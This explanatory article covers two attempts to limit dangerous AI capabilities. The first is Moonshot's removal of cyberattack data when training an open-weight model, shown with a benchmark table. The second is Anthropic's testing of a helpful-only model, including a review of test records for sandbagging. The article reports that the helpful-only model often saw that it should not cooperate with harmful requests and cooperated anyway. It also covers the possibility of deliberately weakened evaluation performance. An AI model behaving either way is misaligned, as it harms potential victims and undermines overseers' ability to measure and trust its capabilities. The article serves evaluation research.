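Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers, so the developer has to build any lasting protection into the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

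| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's comparison is unusually useful because it includes a version of the model trained on the material the company later removed. Removing that material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points gained since Kimi K3.

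That fraction may understate the effect, because a model that already solves 90% of tasks has little room to score higher. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. One way to allow for this ceiling is to compare the logarithm of the odds of success, which was −0.69 for Kimi K3, 2.25 without the cuts and 1.45 as released. On that scale, the cuts cancelled about 27% of the improvement, so most of it still remained.

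The most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general skill at reading code, finding errors and carrying out long tasks. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro to be a strong programmer, and on one coding test it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. In the artificial drug experiment, a model similarly answered harmful questions using facts it had learned from safe sentences. A developer could cut hacking ability further by removing more of the code and problem-solving data, but this would probably make the model a worse programmer.

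Other explanations are possible. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the relevant material. K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, which may have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot filtered the data. K3 could already complete a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model pretrained from scratch on filtered data might show a larger drop.

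The effect on attackers is even smaller if they can use other models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model solved more of the tasks than the released version of Kimi. Attackers can also fine-tune an open model on the missing material, and Moonshot's figures do not measure how much skill this could restore.

Moonshot's method, removing training data, affects every copy of the model, including those the developer no longer controls, but it also makes the model worse for people who defend software. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable block nearly all of the improvement in hacking skill over Opus 4.8, and Anthropic can lift them for verified users, but they offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Constantin reports a coding score only for the released version of Kimi, so it is unclear whether removing data also made it worse at programming.

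### Testing the skills that safeguards hide

Anthropic had to find out what Mythos 5 could do before it could decide which topics to block. Refusals would have hidden some of the model's abilities, so Anthropic ran many of its chemical and biological weapons tests on an earlier helpful-only version. In some tests, experts used that version to plan attacks, while others were automated and covered known biological weapons. Anthropic tested the final version on tasks it does not refuse, such as designing RNA sequences.

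Anthropic did not compare the helpful-only and released versions on the same tasks. It expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, which is plausible given how much knowledge smaller models kept after safety training. But tests on the helpful-only version are only indirect evidence of what the released version could do.

The helpful-only version may also hold back. To check for this, Anthropic collected 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests, of which 1,700 came from the helpful-only version and the rest from the final model. An earlier Claude model scored each record from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort. A researcher then read every record that scored above 1, or above 3 on a separate scale for anything concerning. Only nine did:

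- In two, the helpful-only model was designing DNA fragments for a dangerous virus. It wrote that it would not try hard to help the user avoid the checks that DNA suppliers carry out.
- In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to do the task.
- In one, the model turned down a trick that would have unfairly improved its score.

Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging in the final model. It thinks the helpful-only model's hesitation probably had little effect on the results, because the model usually did the work anyway and pointed out weaknesses in its answers. The low threshold for human review makes this check fairly sensitive to hesitation the model expressed, but less sensitive to silent sandbagging.

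In a separate set of about 1,450 simulated investigations, the helpful-only version, like the final model, rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. But its actions matched its stated views less well than the final model's did, and it often recognised that an AI should not cooperate with a harmful request and then cooperated. Other helpful-only Claude models have expressed regret after complying, so removing refusals seems to leave some of the underlying values in place.

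Even a direct comparison between the two versions would not fully isolate the effect of safety training, because the helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training and Anthropic describes such versions as models whose harmlessness it has trained away. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to give a copy of a helpful model only safety training, then test it against the original on tasks that neither refuses. Anthropic already has suitable tasks, such as the RNA design problems, but it has not published such a comparison.
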